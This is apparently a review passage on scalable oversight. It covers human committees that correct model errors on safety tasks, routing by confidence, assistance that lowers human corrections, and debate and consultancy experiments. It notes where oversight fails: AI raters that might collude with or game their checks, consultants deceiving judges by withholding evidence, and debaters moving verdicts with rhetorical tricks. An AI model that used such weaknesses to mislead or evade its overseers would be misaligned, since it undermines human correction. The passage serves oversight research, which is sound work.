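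Much of the opportunity also has little to do with catching dangerous behaviour. On CulturalBench, raters mark each of four possible answers as true or false, and usually exactly one is true. Sonnet often marked several as true, and people corrected it on 96 such questions, about a fifth of all opportunity items. A developer could probably remove many of these errors by telling Sonnet that usually only one answer is true. On Attune, committees matched the user's choice on only 46% of the test items, no better than chance, so luck could explain many of their successes where Sonnet was wrong.

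The robot tasks give better evidence that people notice things models miss. Among tasks with detailed instructions, committees refused 48 unsafe ones that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that committees accepted. The committees were also too cautious, refusing 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. On a set of insider-trading reports in Liar's Bench, Sonnet called reports deceptive more often than the committees did. It was wrong about 31 honest reports that the committees judged correctly, but it also caught four deceptive ones that they missed.

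### People compared with a second model

A developer who wants a second opinion could also ask another model, which would be faster and cheaper than asking a committee of three people. Shi and colleagues compared these options by measuring the correlation between two parties' successes. The correlation is 1 if both are always right on the same items and 0 if their errors are independent. It was 0.41 between a committee and a model, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

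On the test items, Gemini was slightly more accurate than the committees (64.9% and 64.6%). But a perfect selector choosing between Sonnet's and Gemini's answers would have scored 74.9%, compared with 79.1% if it chose between Sonnet's and a committee's. The committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sources. As the pooling experiments also showed, a less accurate partner can be more useful if it makes different mistakes. Because both figures assume perfect selection, the study does not show that a real selector could gain the extra four points.

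### Fewer corrections with assistance

The two kinds of assistance were improved versions of those in the first study. In one, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with a short reason for each. The answers appeared in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that raters would not simply choose the one it was most confident in. In the other, Gemini divided the item into subtasks and had to explain how each related to the overall question, to prevent another gardening failure. It answered the subtasks it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

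Committee accuracy was 62.5% unaided, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. These totals differ little, but they combine items that each assisting model got right when tested alone with items it got wrong. The next table separates the two groups. Its figures for right answers, opportunity and the oracle are derived from the published results.

| | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidates | Unaided | With Gemini's subtasks |
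|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy where the model was right | 76.3% | 83.6% | 77.8% | 89.3% |
| Committee accuracy where the model was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Committee accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
| Oracle accuracy | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |

With candidate answers, committees gained 7.3 points on the 65.3% of items that Sonnet got right, which added 4.8 points to their overall accuracy. They lost 16.1 points on the other 34.7%, which subtracted 5.6 points. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than one point, but the committees corrected 44% fewer of Sonnet's errors. With subtasks, the gain on the items Gemini got right outweighed the loss on the items it got wrong, so overall accuracy rose by two points even though corrections fell by 40%.

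Replacing unaided raters with assisted ones because the assisted raters have higher overall accuracy would therefore produce a committee that behaves more like the model. If the developer already has the model's answers, the raters' improvement on items the model gets right adds very little, because people were supposed to correct the model's mistakes.

The same thing happened on the robot tasks, where a missed error could injure someone. Unaided committees judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% when they had candidate answers and 84.9% when they had subtasks. They therefore let through about 19% of unsafe plans with candidate answers and 15% with subtasks, up from about 10% unaided. Accuracy on safe plans rose, and overall accuracy on the test items for all robot tasks fell by only about two points with candidate answers and less than one with subtasks.

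On Liar's Bench, when the answer Sonnet preferred was wrong but another candidate answer shown to raters was right, only 11% of the raters who picked a candidate chose the right one. The raters could not see which answer Sonnet preferred, so its written reasons probably persuaded them. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. All three unaided raters correctly labelled this "not deceptive". Sonnet gave reasons for both answers but made a stronger case for deception, and all three assisted raters chose that answer, though on average they were less confident than the unaided raters.

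Subtasks often left people with little to do. On CulturalBench, Gemini had filled in 96% of them, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Subtasks could also make a correct answer from the model look wrong. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a given number of years after those of two other people. Gemini could find the director on its own, but its subtasks gave each of the three raters a different starting fact, and they arrived at three different wrong directors.

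In the first study, raters' accuracy on the questions the model got wrong did not fall when they saw two suggestions. That may be because the researchers tested only questions on which the model was unsure. Without help, raters correctly answered only 19.3% of the questions the model got wrong, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

### How much assistance explains

The fall in corrections is large and appears with both methods, in individual raters' accuracy as well as in the votes. But Shi and colleagues collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random, so the comparisons are observational. Some of the difference may come from who took part.

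This matters most for the unsafe plans. Only 11 people rated the robot tasks unaided, making about 175 judgements each, while 21 rated them with candidate answers (about 91 each) and 43 with subtasks (about 45 each). The unaided raters therefore had much more practice. The Gemini fact-checkers became considerably more accurate as they gained experience, so practice could account for part of the fall from 89.7%.

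Sonnet always supplied the candidate answers and Gemini always supplied the subtasks, because the researchers lacked the resources to test every combination. It is therefore unclear from the results whether subtasks are the better method or Gemini is the better assistant. Both models also assisted without web search, although they had used it when tested alone on FACTS and CulturalBench. With candidate answers, committee accuracy on FACTS fell by 26 points. Without FACTS, overall accuracy would have risen by about 1.3 points instead of falling slightly. But FACTS explains little of the loss of corrections. Sonnet was wrong on only about 56 FACTS questions, so even if assistance had prevented a correction on every one, they would account for only four of the 16 points.

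All the raters were crowd workers. A security engineer reading an agent's log might be better at resisting a bad explanation, but the clinicians and radiologists in earlier studies also had problems with advice.

### Routing on the larger set

Shi and colleagues tested routing in 260 configurations, each combining one source with a pair of human and model answers, a confidence measure and a way of rescaling it. They chose the best routing rule for each configuration after seeing the test results, which favours routing. Even so, routing was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the human or the model alone, whichever was better.

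That comparison is strict, because a designer would not know in advance whether people or the model would do better on each source. Across the whole test set, using whichever answer had the higher confidence was 0.9 points more accurate than the model alone, for both Sonnet and Gemini. FACTS was again the best case, with accuracy rising from 81.2% for Sonnet alone to about 86%. The overall gain is still much smaller than the 12 points or more that an oracle would have added.

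The AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the three raters. Rescaling the models' confidence greatly reduced the average calibration error across all sources combined, to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within single sources stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. A model can be overconfident about robots and underconfident about films, and these errors cancel out in the combined figure, which doesn't help a designer who routes only robot tasks.

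The most important errors were again the hardest to find. On the robot and deception tasks, three routing methods all missed the same 59% of the available human corrections, compared with 3% or 4% on the other sources. In 39 cases on unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the committee was right, and the rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer in all 39. Some rules hardly routed at all, including one that always chose Gemini and so missed all 418 corrections that people could have made.

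The researchers also tried routing questions by subject. In the first study, people were better at noticing social manipulation, such as an assistant coaxing out an email address, while the AI was better with suspicious links and code. The researchers put these patterns into instructions for a separate language model, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. The patterns did not carry over to the new tasks, where this routing gained about five points on Liar's Bench but lost seven on CulturalBench, and averaged about one point below the AI alone.

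Combining routing with assistance did not help either. Routing already keeps the model's answer on most items the model gets right, so making raters more accurate on those items adds little, and routing does not recover the lost corrections. Raters who worked with subtasks also reported more confidence, so the routing rule used their answers more often. Final accuracy was 0.5 points lower than with unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

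### Whether people should stay involved

Despite these disappointing results, several researchers who hoped to improve oversight by adding people have explained why they still want to. In a post about the Gemini experiment, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, and that an AI's decision cannot match those values if nobody would endorse it even after careful thought. They also warn that AI raters could learn to collude with the systems they check, or behave well during training and differently afterwards.

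The correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini gives the second argument some support, since it shows that models from different companies make many of the same errors. A monitor built from the same model as the system it watches would presumably share even more errors with it. But shared errors are not collusion, and neither study included models that were trying to mislead their raters.

A critic who replied to the post doubted that people can reliably report even their own values. Their answers change with the wording of the question, and they may disagree with those answers on reflection. A sufficiently capable AI could also predict what a human committee would decide, and the committee would not need to meet if the prediction were accurate. The critic added that real committees are easier to manipulate than predicted ones. Bridgers and colleagues replied that someone would still have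 to check the predictions, and keep checking them as values changed, but accepted that people might then be needed less often.

Attune is the closest test of this disagreement, because the right answer is what a particular person preferred. Sonnet matched that person's choice on 53% of the test items, and committees of strangers matched it on 46%. This gives the critic slight support at most, since both scores are close to chance and the raters could not see the earlier conversation that the person had in mind.

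Jain has since left Google DeepMind to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit that builds combined human and AI judges, so he has a stake in whether the combination works. The small gain in the Gemini experiment had discouraged some of his colleagues, but he thought they had only begun to explore the idea, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Former Google Researchers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid to Prevent Rogue Models* (2026). He and his co-founder, Joshua Jacob, accept that AI may be the best judge of AI, but they do not want to start by assuming so. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, objects to relying on general benchmarks at all. She compares safety testing to medicine, where regulators approve a drug for a particular illness and dose.

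## People judging debates between stronger models

In the safety experiments, raters who saw a model's reasons for a wrong answer often gave up a right one, and nobody pointed out the flaws in those reasons. In a debate, an opposing model can point them out, and a person who knows less about the subject than either model judges between the two.

### How a judge can decide without knowing the answer

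Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a game for training AI systems:

1. Two systems receive the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, which encourages each system to expose the other's mistakes.

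One of the paper's examples is a debate about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge would not have thought of either point but can weigh both once a debater raises them.

For example, suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to a billion, which is more than the judge has time to count. The debater must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, and the judge subtracts to get the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opponent identifies a half with a false count. The debater then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds, only a single number is in dispute,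 and the judge tests whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues proved that a judge limited to quick calculations could settle a very large class of problems by judging a debate, including many that the judge could never solve alone. Their proof assumes that both debaters always make the best possible move and that the judge makes no mistake at the last step. They offer the proof as an analogy for debates in ordinary language, where the method depends on whether "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Only experiments can show whether that is true of human judges.

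Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions before deciding. The experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always defers scores 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, where a model may learn to convince raters who cannot check its claims.

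### Early experiments with short stories

The first tests with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. Judges had 90 seconds with the story. Quotations the writers picked made judges more accurate, but adding the writers' arguments did not improve accuracy further.

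Those arguments included no rebuttals, so Parrish and colleagues added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) and gave judges up to five minutes. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time without arguments and 72.2% with both rounds, a difference that could be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge altogether. Their debaters, mostly student debaters at New York University, could read it and quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. They were more accurate in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies. Judges needed less evidence when an opponent was there to object to false claims. With no opponent, consultants who argued for the wrong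 answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding the passage that would have settled the question.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues repeated the test with language models as debaters. The debater, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive.

| Experiment | Who argued | Judge could read the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
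|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | For up to five minutes | 74.8% | Not tested | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | No | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | No | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | No | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate when GPT-4 argued, partly because it was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one.

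Debate raised accuracy only where the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Such a judge starts out nearly guessing and has no opinion about the story, so almost anything the debaters quote is useful. The Gemini raters, who could search the web, showed no clear gain from seeing two opposing fact-checks. Real overseers may also have mistaken beliefs about the subject, and Michael and colleagues say they did not test judges with strong views.

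### Recording what judges believe first

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on such judges without hiding a text from them. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical subjects that they expected few people to know well, such as nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). For each pair, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three rounds of up to 100 words.

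The study used 507 people, each in only one session. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that people have or have not built aircraft that fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to keep the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read the debate and chose again.

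In one debate, a debater defended the true statement that the United States had held back an existing market by banning supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The debater cited Concorde, the British-French airliner that began commercial service in 1976. The opponent answered that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, so there had been nothing to ban.

In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for the number of tests). In consultancy it went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Two other groups read a debate, answered alone and then discussed it, and the table gives their answers from before the discussion.

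| Condition | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| Debate, before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 16.5% | 5.5% |
| Debate, before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 17.1% | 13.3% |

The final accuracy of 57.6% understates how much debate helped, because people in this group started below the 50% expected from guessing. Debate mostly changed the minds of those who were wrong. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong answer, 19 switched (35%), compared with four of the 38 who started with the right one (11%). If people had switched equally often whether they started right or wrong, accuracy would have risen slightly, to about 46%, because more of them started with the wrong answer.

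People changed their minds more often after consultancy (34 out of 80) than after debate (23 out of 92), but in consultancy, those who were initially right did so at nearly the same rate as those who were initially wrong (44% and 41%). Average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, also rose more after consultancy (from 57 to 73) than after debate (from 58 to 68).

### How large the benefit is

Judges in the main debate condition improved, but the result doesn't show that they ended up better than a coin toss. Their final accuracy was 57.6% among 92 people, with a 95% interval of about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. This was nine points higher than after consultancy, a gap that could easily arise by chance in groups this small. People who began with the wrong general belief improved from 20% to 44%, which is still worse than guessing.

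The two groups that later held discussions had done the same thing as the main group up to that point, so combining all three gives a better estimate. Among the 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This ten-point gain is smaller than the 16-point gain in the main group, which had the lowest starting accuracy and the largest rise of the three. But the final accuracy is now clearly above chance, with an interval of about 53% to 64%.

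Voting increased the benefit. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of these people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, though the members never met. When each vote was weighted by the person's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). A plain majority vote reached 62.5%, which is only two fewer correct groups out of 72, too small a difference to show that weighting by confidence helps.

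Real discussion did not raise people's accuracy, which was 63.0% beforehand and 62.2% afterwards, although their confidence rose. Confidence straight after a debate was more informative. Across a pool of people who had read debates, 61% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of at least 85. A routing rule could keep these high-confidence answers, which made up 28% of the total, and send the rest elsewhere.

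Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the second question after it, which is not significantly better than guessing (p = 1.0 after correction). Carro and colleagues argue that the final figure is close to the 57.6% in the main condition, but the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better. The data are therefore compatible with nearly all of the benefit disappearing and don't establish that it carries over.

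It is also unclear how well the task represents expert work. Many of the disputes depend on a fact that a web search would settle, such as whether Concorde ever carried passengers, and the researchers told participants not to look anything up. Debate might help people less if they could check, as in the experiments with stories, or it might help them more by showing them what to check.

### Models as judges of the same debates

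Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to several AI models. The table shows results for models that received no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

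The rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant (p = .044), as was the large drop for Gemma, a small model from Google. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 was not quite significant (p = .068). Sonnet's accuracy also fell in consultancy, where it heard only one side, from 84.4% to 76.6%, so debate was not clearly worse for it than consultancy.

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct themselves, with weaker models, which do not. But unlike the people, most of the models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain. This fits other evidence that debate helps a judge only when the debaters know more than the judge. Even after its accuracy fell, Sonnet was about 20 points more accurate than the people.

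To give the model judges errors that debate could correct, the researchers told half of them to hold the false general belief and half to hold the true one, which brought starting accuracy down to about 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, gains similar in size to the people's ten points, while Sonnet fell from 52.3% to 50.8%. The title is therefore too sweeping, although a model told to hold a belief may not revise its answer for the same reasons as a mistaken person. The instructions also told the models to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, and some models may have followed that instruction more readily than others.

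Someone who only wants the right answers to these questions would do much better to ask Sonnet directly and accept its answers than to have a person judge a debate between two copies of a stronger model. But debate is meant for cases where nobody can trust the direct answer, and Sonnet had no incentive to mislead here.

### Claims that people already argue about

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used 121 claims about COVID-19, a topic on which people often have strong opinions. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics as judges. GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judges could question it in both debates and consultancies. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

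| Judges | Debate: before and after | Consultancy: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Its advantage over consultancy was 15 points for the mainstream group and 5 points for the sceptics, but the 5-point advantage and the difference between the groups could both be due to chance.

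The consultancy results also show how persuasive a single advocate can be. When the consultant contradicted the judge's first answer, judges switched to its answer 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. The corresponding figures in the advice datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were 34% and 20%. In terms of signal detection theory, the consultancy judges were only a little better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination of 0.65, compared with 0.43), but they leaned towards accepting the answer (response bias of −0.34), while people in the advice datasets leaned towards rejecting it (0.63). The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who reject a bare answer may be persuaded by a model that argues for it and replies to their questions.

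One objection to the comparison is that consultancy does badly because the experimenter makes the consultant wrong half the time. Judges in this study answered correctly in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 70% of the time, consultancy would match debate at about 70% accuracy. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would score 79%, although they could score 90% by always accepting its answer. Debate's advantage therefore depends on the consultant being wrong fairly often. Supporters of debate can reply that an overseer does not know how often an untrusted model is misleading, and that debate does not require an estimate.

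The study is a weaker test of prejudice than its subject suggests. Before any intervention, the sceptics were only about two to four points less accurate than the people with mainstream views, so general opinions about COVID-19 had little effect on how people judged these particular claims. The corresponding gap was much larger in the main debate condition of Carro and colleagues' study, at 62% to 20%. Rahman and colleagues' participants also judged several claims each, so the 896 sessions provide less independent evidence than 896 people judging one claim each would. Some participants may have learned along the way that consultants often lie.

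### Debaters who use rhetorical tricks

Both studies asked whether judges can overcome their own mistaken beliefs. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a debater can win by exploiting the way people think. They generated debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The culprit's pointed heels have left marks in the carpet, while an innocent colonel has coat pockets large enough to hide the necklace.

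Each story had one plain debate and 16 manipulated ones, in which one side used one of four techniques:

- anchoring, which keeps returning to the facts the judge heard first
- verbosity, which makes the same case at greater length
- fallacies, such as presenting two possibilities as the only ones
- jargon, which dresses the argument in legal or forensic language

In half of the manipulated debates, the side accusing the culprit used the technique, and in the other half, the side accusing the innocent suspect did. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate without having read the story. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = .002). The published figures imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the truthful side used a technique and about 43% of the time when the other side did. None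 of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect on its own, though each estimate was between 7 and 11 points.

This effect is close in size to the ten points that people gained from debate in Carro and colleagues' study. The two tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but if only the dishonest debater used such techniques, they might cancel much of the benefit.

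The best reply in defence of debate is that Liu and colleagues' manipulated versions removed the safeguard that debate is supposed to provide. They rewrote only the turns of the side using the technique and left the other side's turns as they were in the plain debate. The opponent was therefore rebutting an argument that the judge never saw, and could not point out a fallacy or translate the jargon. The researchers also kept a manipulated debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the other, so the effect is larger than one would expect from an unselected set.

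Liu and colleagues reasonably respond to the concern about selection that a model trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked on its judges, and could adapt its rhetoric to each person, which did not happen in these debates. They also point out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it. Only 30% of participants who saw a manipulated debate could say which debater was using a technique. Those who could were less likely to side with that debater (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but they were no better at finding the culprit.

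The paper also reports that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. It attributes the difference to speaking order, but the truthful side spoke first in the same two stories for every judge, and those stories may have been easier. Accuracy varied greatly between stories, from 29% to 72% among people who explained their verdicts. An order effect is still plausible, because 71% of judges in the plain debates chose the first speaker, who was right in only two of the four stories. Testing it would require debates on the same story in both orders. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by having both sides write each round at the same time and showing the arguments in both orders.

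A more serious result for debate is that people were right only about 51% of the time even when neither side used a technique. The task was hard because the innocent suspect was always the innocent character whom the story's readers had suspected most. The debaters also had to work from preselected facts and could not bring new evidence into their rebuttals. Nobody recorded participants' verdicts before the debate, so 51% could be better than they would have done from the facts alone, or the arguments may not have helped them at all.

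## Weaker AI models judging stronger ones

Experiments with human judges are slow and expensive, which helps to explain why the groups in the debate studies were small. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people but more than 75,000 by language models. Many researchers now replace the human judge with a language model weaker than the system it oversees. They can set the judge's accuracy by choosing a smaller model or restricting its reasoning, and can give several judges the same transcripts.

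Using weaker models in place of human judges has drawbacks. The safety experiments suggest that a model judge shares more errors with the model it judges than a person would. Model judges may also respond to arguments differently than people do, since debates that helped people had mixed effects on models. An experiment without people cannot show whether people could follow the arguments of a far more capable AI.

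### Judges that can see all the evidence

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine sets of two-option questions. The study used 128 questions from each set and about five million language model calls. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

In three of the sets, only the debaters could read the text a question was about. Debate made every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, more accurate than answering without the text, but all the judges did better when they could read it themselves. In five other sets, judges and debaters had the same information. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but not reliably more accurate than when they answered alone. Compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no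 clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma was too weak to learn from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so its result has little bearing on the oversight of stronger models.

As in the human studies, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the researchers also separately analysed the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen itself. The model would have chosen correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text and 84% of text questions with nothing hidden. With only these consultancies counted, judges were more accurate on the hidden-text questions with a consultant than in the equivalent debates. Debate still had an advantage where the model had chosen wrongly, because judges were much better at noticing the error when an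 opponent disputed it, but they also rejected more of the model's right answers.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates why debate helps some judges and not others. In its version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem and defends its solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. Neither arrangement forces a model to defend an answer it would not have given.

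The test set combined 976 programming-contest problems, where a solution had to pass hidden tests, with ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 logic puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. Both sets were marked automatically. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed solution. Rejecting a wrong solution did not reveal the right one, as it would if the judge were choosing between two options.

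Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which takes account of how well a judge recognises both right and wrong answers. For right answers, the F1 score is

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C),

where A is the number of right answers the judge accepts, B the number of wrong answers it accepts and C the number of right answers it rejects. A second F1 score does the same for wrong answers, with acceptance and rejection swapped. Macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75% of the proposer's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is correct 75% of the time. Its F1 scores are 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43. Deference therefore does badly on this measure.

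The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate, on a scale from 0 to 100. Labels such as "122B" in the model names give the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
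| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. When the judge had simpler instructions, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more reliable figure. Debate therefore added about 7 to 16 points in three pairings and had no detectable effect in the other two.

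Neither the judge's solve rate nor the gap between judge and proposer explains which judges gained from debate. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles and gained, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of its problems and did not. In both the first and fourth rows, the proposer solved about nine percentage points more problems than the judge, but only the judge in the first row gained.

### Better than the judge, and checked by the judge

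Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a "usable advantage". This requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling whether the proposed answer is right, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just repeating them.

The two accuracy columns in the next table are calculated from the paper's error counts. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts that included some checking of its own, such as running through the program with a new input.

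| Judge | Judge right, seeing only the answer | Critic right | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 78% | 89% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 83% | 80% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75% | 76% | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was 11 to 15 points more accurate than the judge. In the other two, the critic was about as accurate as the judge or slightly worse, so it could add little. Solving a problem and checking a solution are different skills, and gpt-oss-20B judged 83% of the answers correctly without help, although it could solve only 59% of the problems.

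Two examples show how differently judges checked the critic's claims. One programming problem asked for a tree (a branching network of points) whose branch sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program accepted some totals that were too small to be possible. Without a critic, Qwen3.5-35B ran through the sample inputs, found no error and accepted the program. After the critic gave a formula for the smallest possible total, Qwen3.5-35B rederived the formula, tested it on a tree with three points and rejected the program. On another problem, the critic correctly pointed out that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

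The evidence is weaker for the second part of the condition than for the first. Both parts failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment cannot show what happens when only one of them fails. The figures for checking also rely on labels that another language model, Claude Opus, gave to samples of the verdicts, and no one measured how well those labels agreed with human ones.

The successful judges also did little better than if they had always copied the critic's verdict, which would have made them right on 89%, 91% and 78% of answers. With debate, they scored 88%, 92% and 81%. If a critic is honest and more accurate than the judge, deferring to it works about as well as checking its claims. Checking would matter much more if the judge could not trust the critic.

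The condition rests on only five pairings, and the researchers present it as a hypothesis. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models, so general ability may partly explain the result. A follow-up test on the first pairing gives the best support for the critic's advantage, because it changed only the judge. When the 122B model replaced the 35B judge and read the same transcripts, debate's gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the critic had less of an advantage over the new judge. The new judge scored 80.5 in consultancy, compared with 69.2 for the old one, but both scored about 83 or 84 with debate.

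### Rejecting wrong answers

Most of debate's gain over consultancy came from the judge catching more of the proposer's mistakes. In the three successful pairings, the F1 score for wrong answers rose by 21 to 25 points, while the score for right answers rose by 4 to 7. As a share of all verdicts, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and right answers that it rejected fell by less than two.

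The proposer's defence helped judges recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more convincing. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answer, it rejected right answers in 21.0% of its verdicts and accepted wrong ones in 16.0%. After it read the proposer's defence, the first figure fell to 2.5% and the second rose to 27.7%. Adding a critic lowered them to 0.8% and 18.5%. Assistance had a similar effect on the human committees in the safety experiments.

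Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer worse in training than rejecting a right one, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that a faulty solution is acceptable.

### One critique or several rounds

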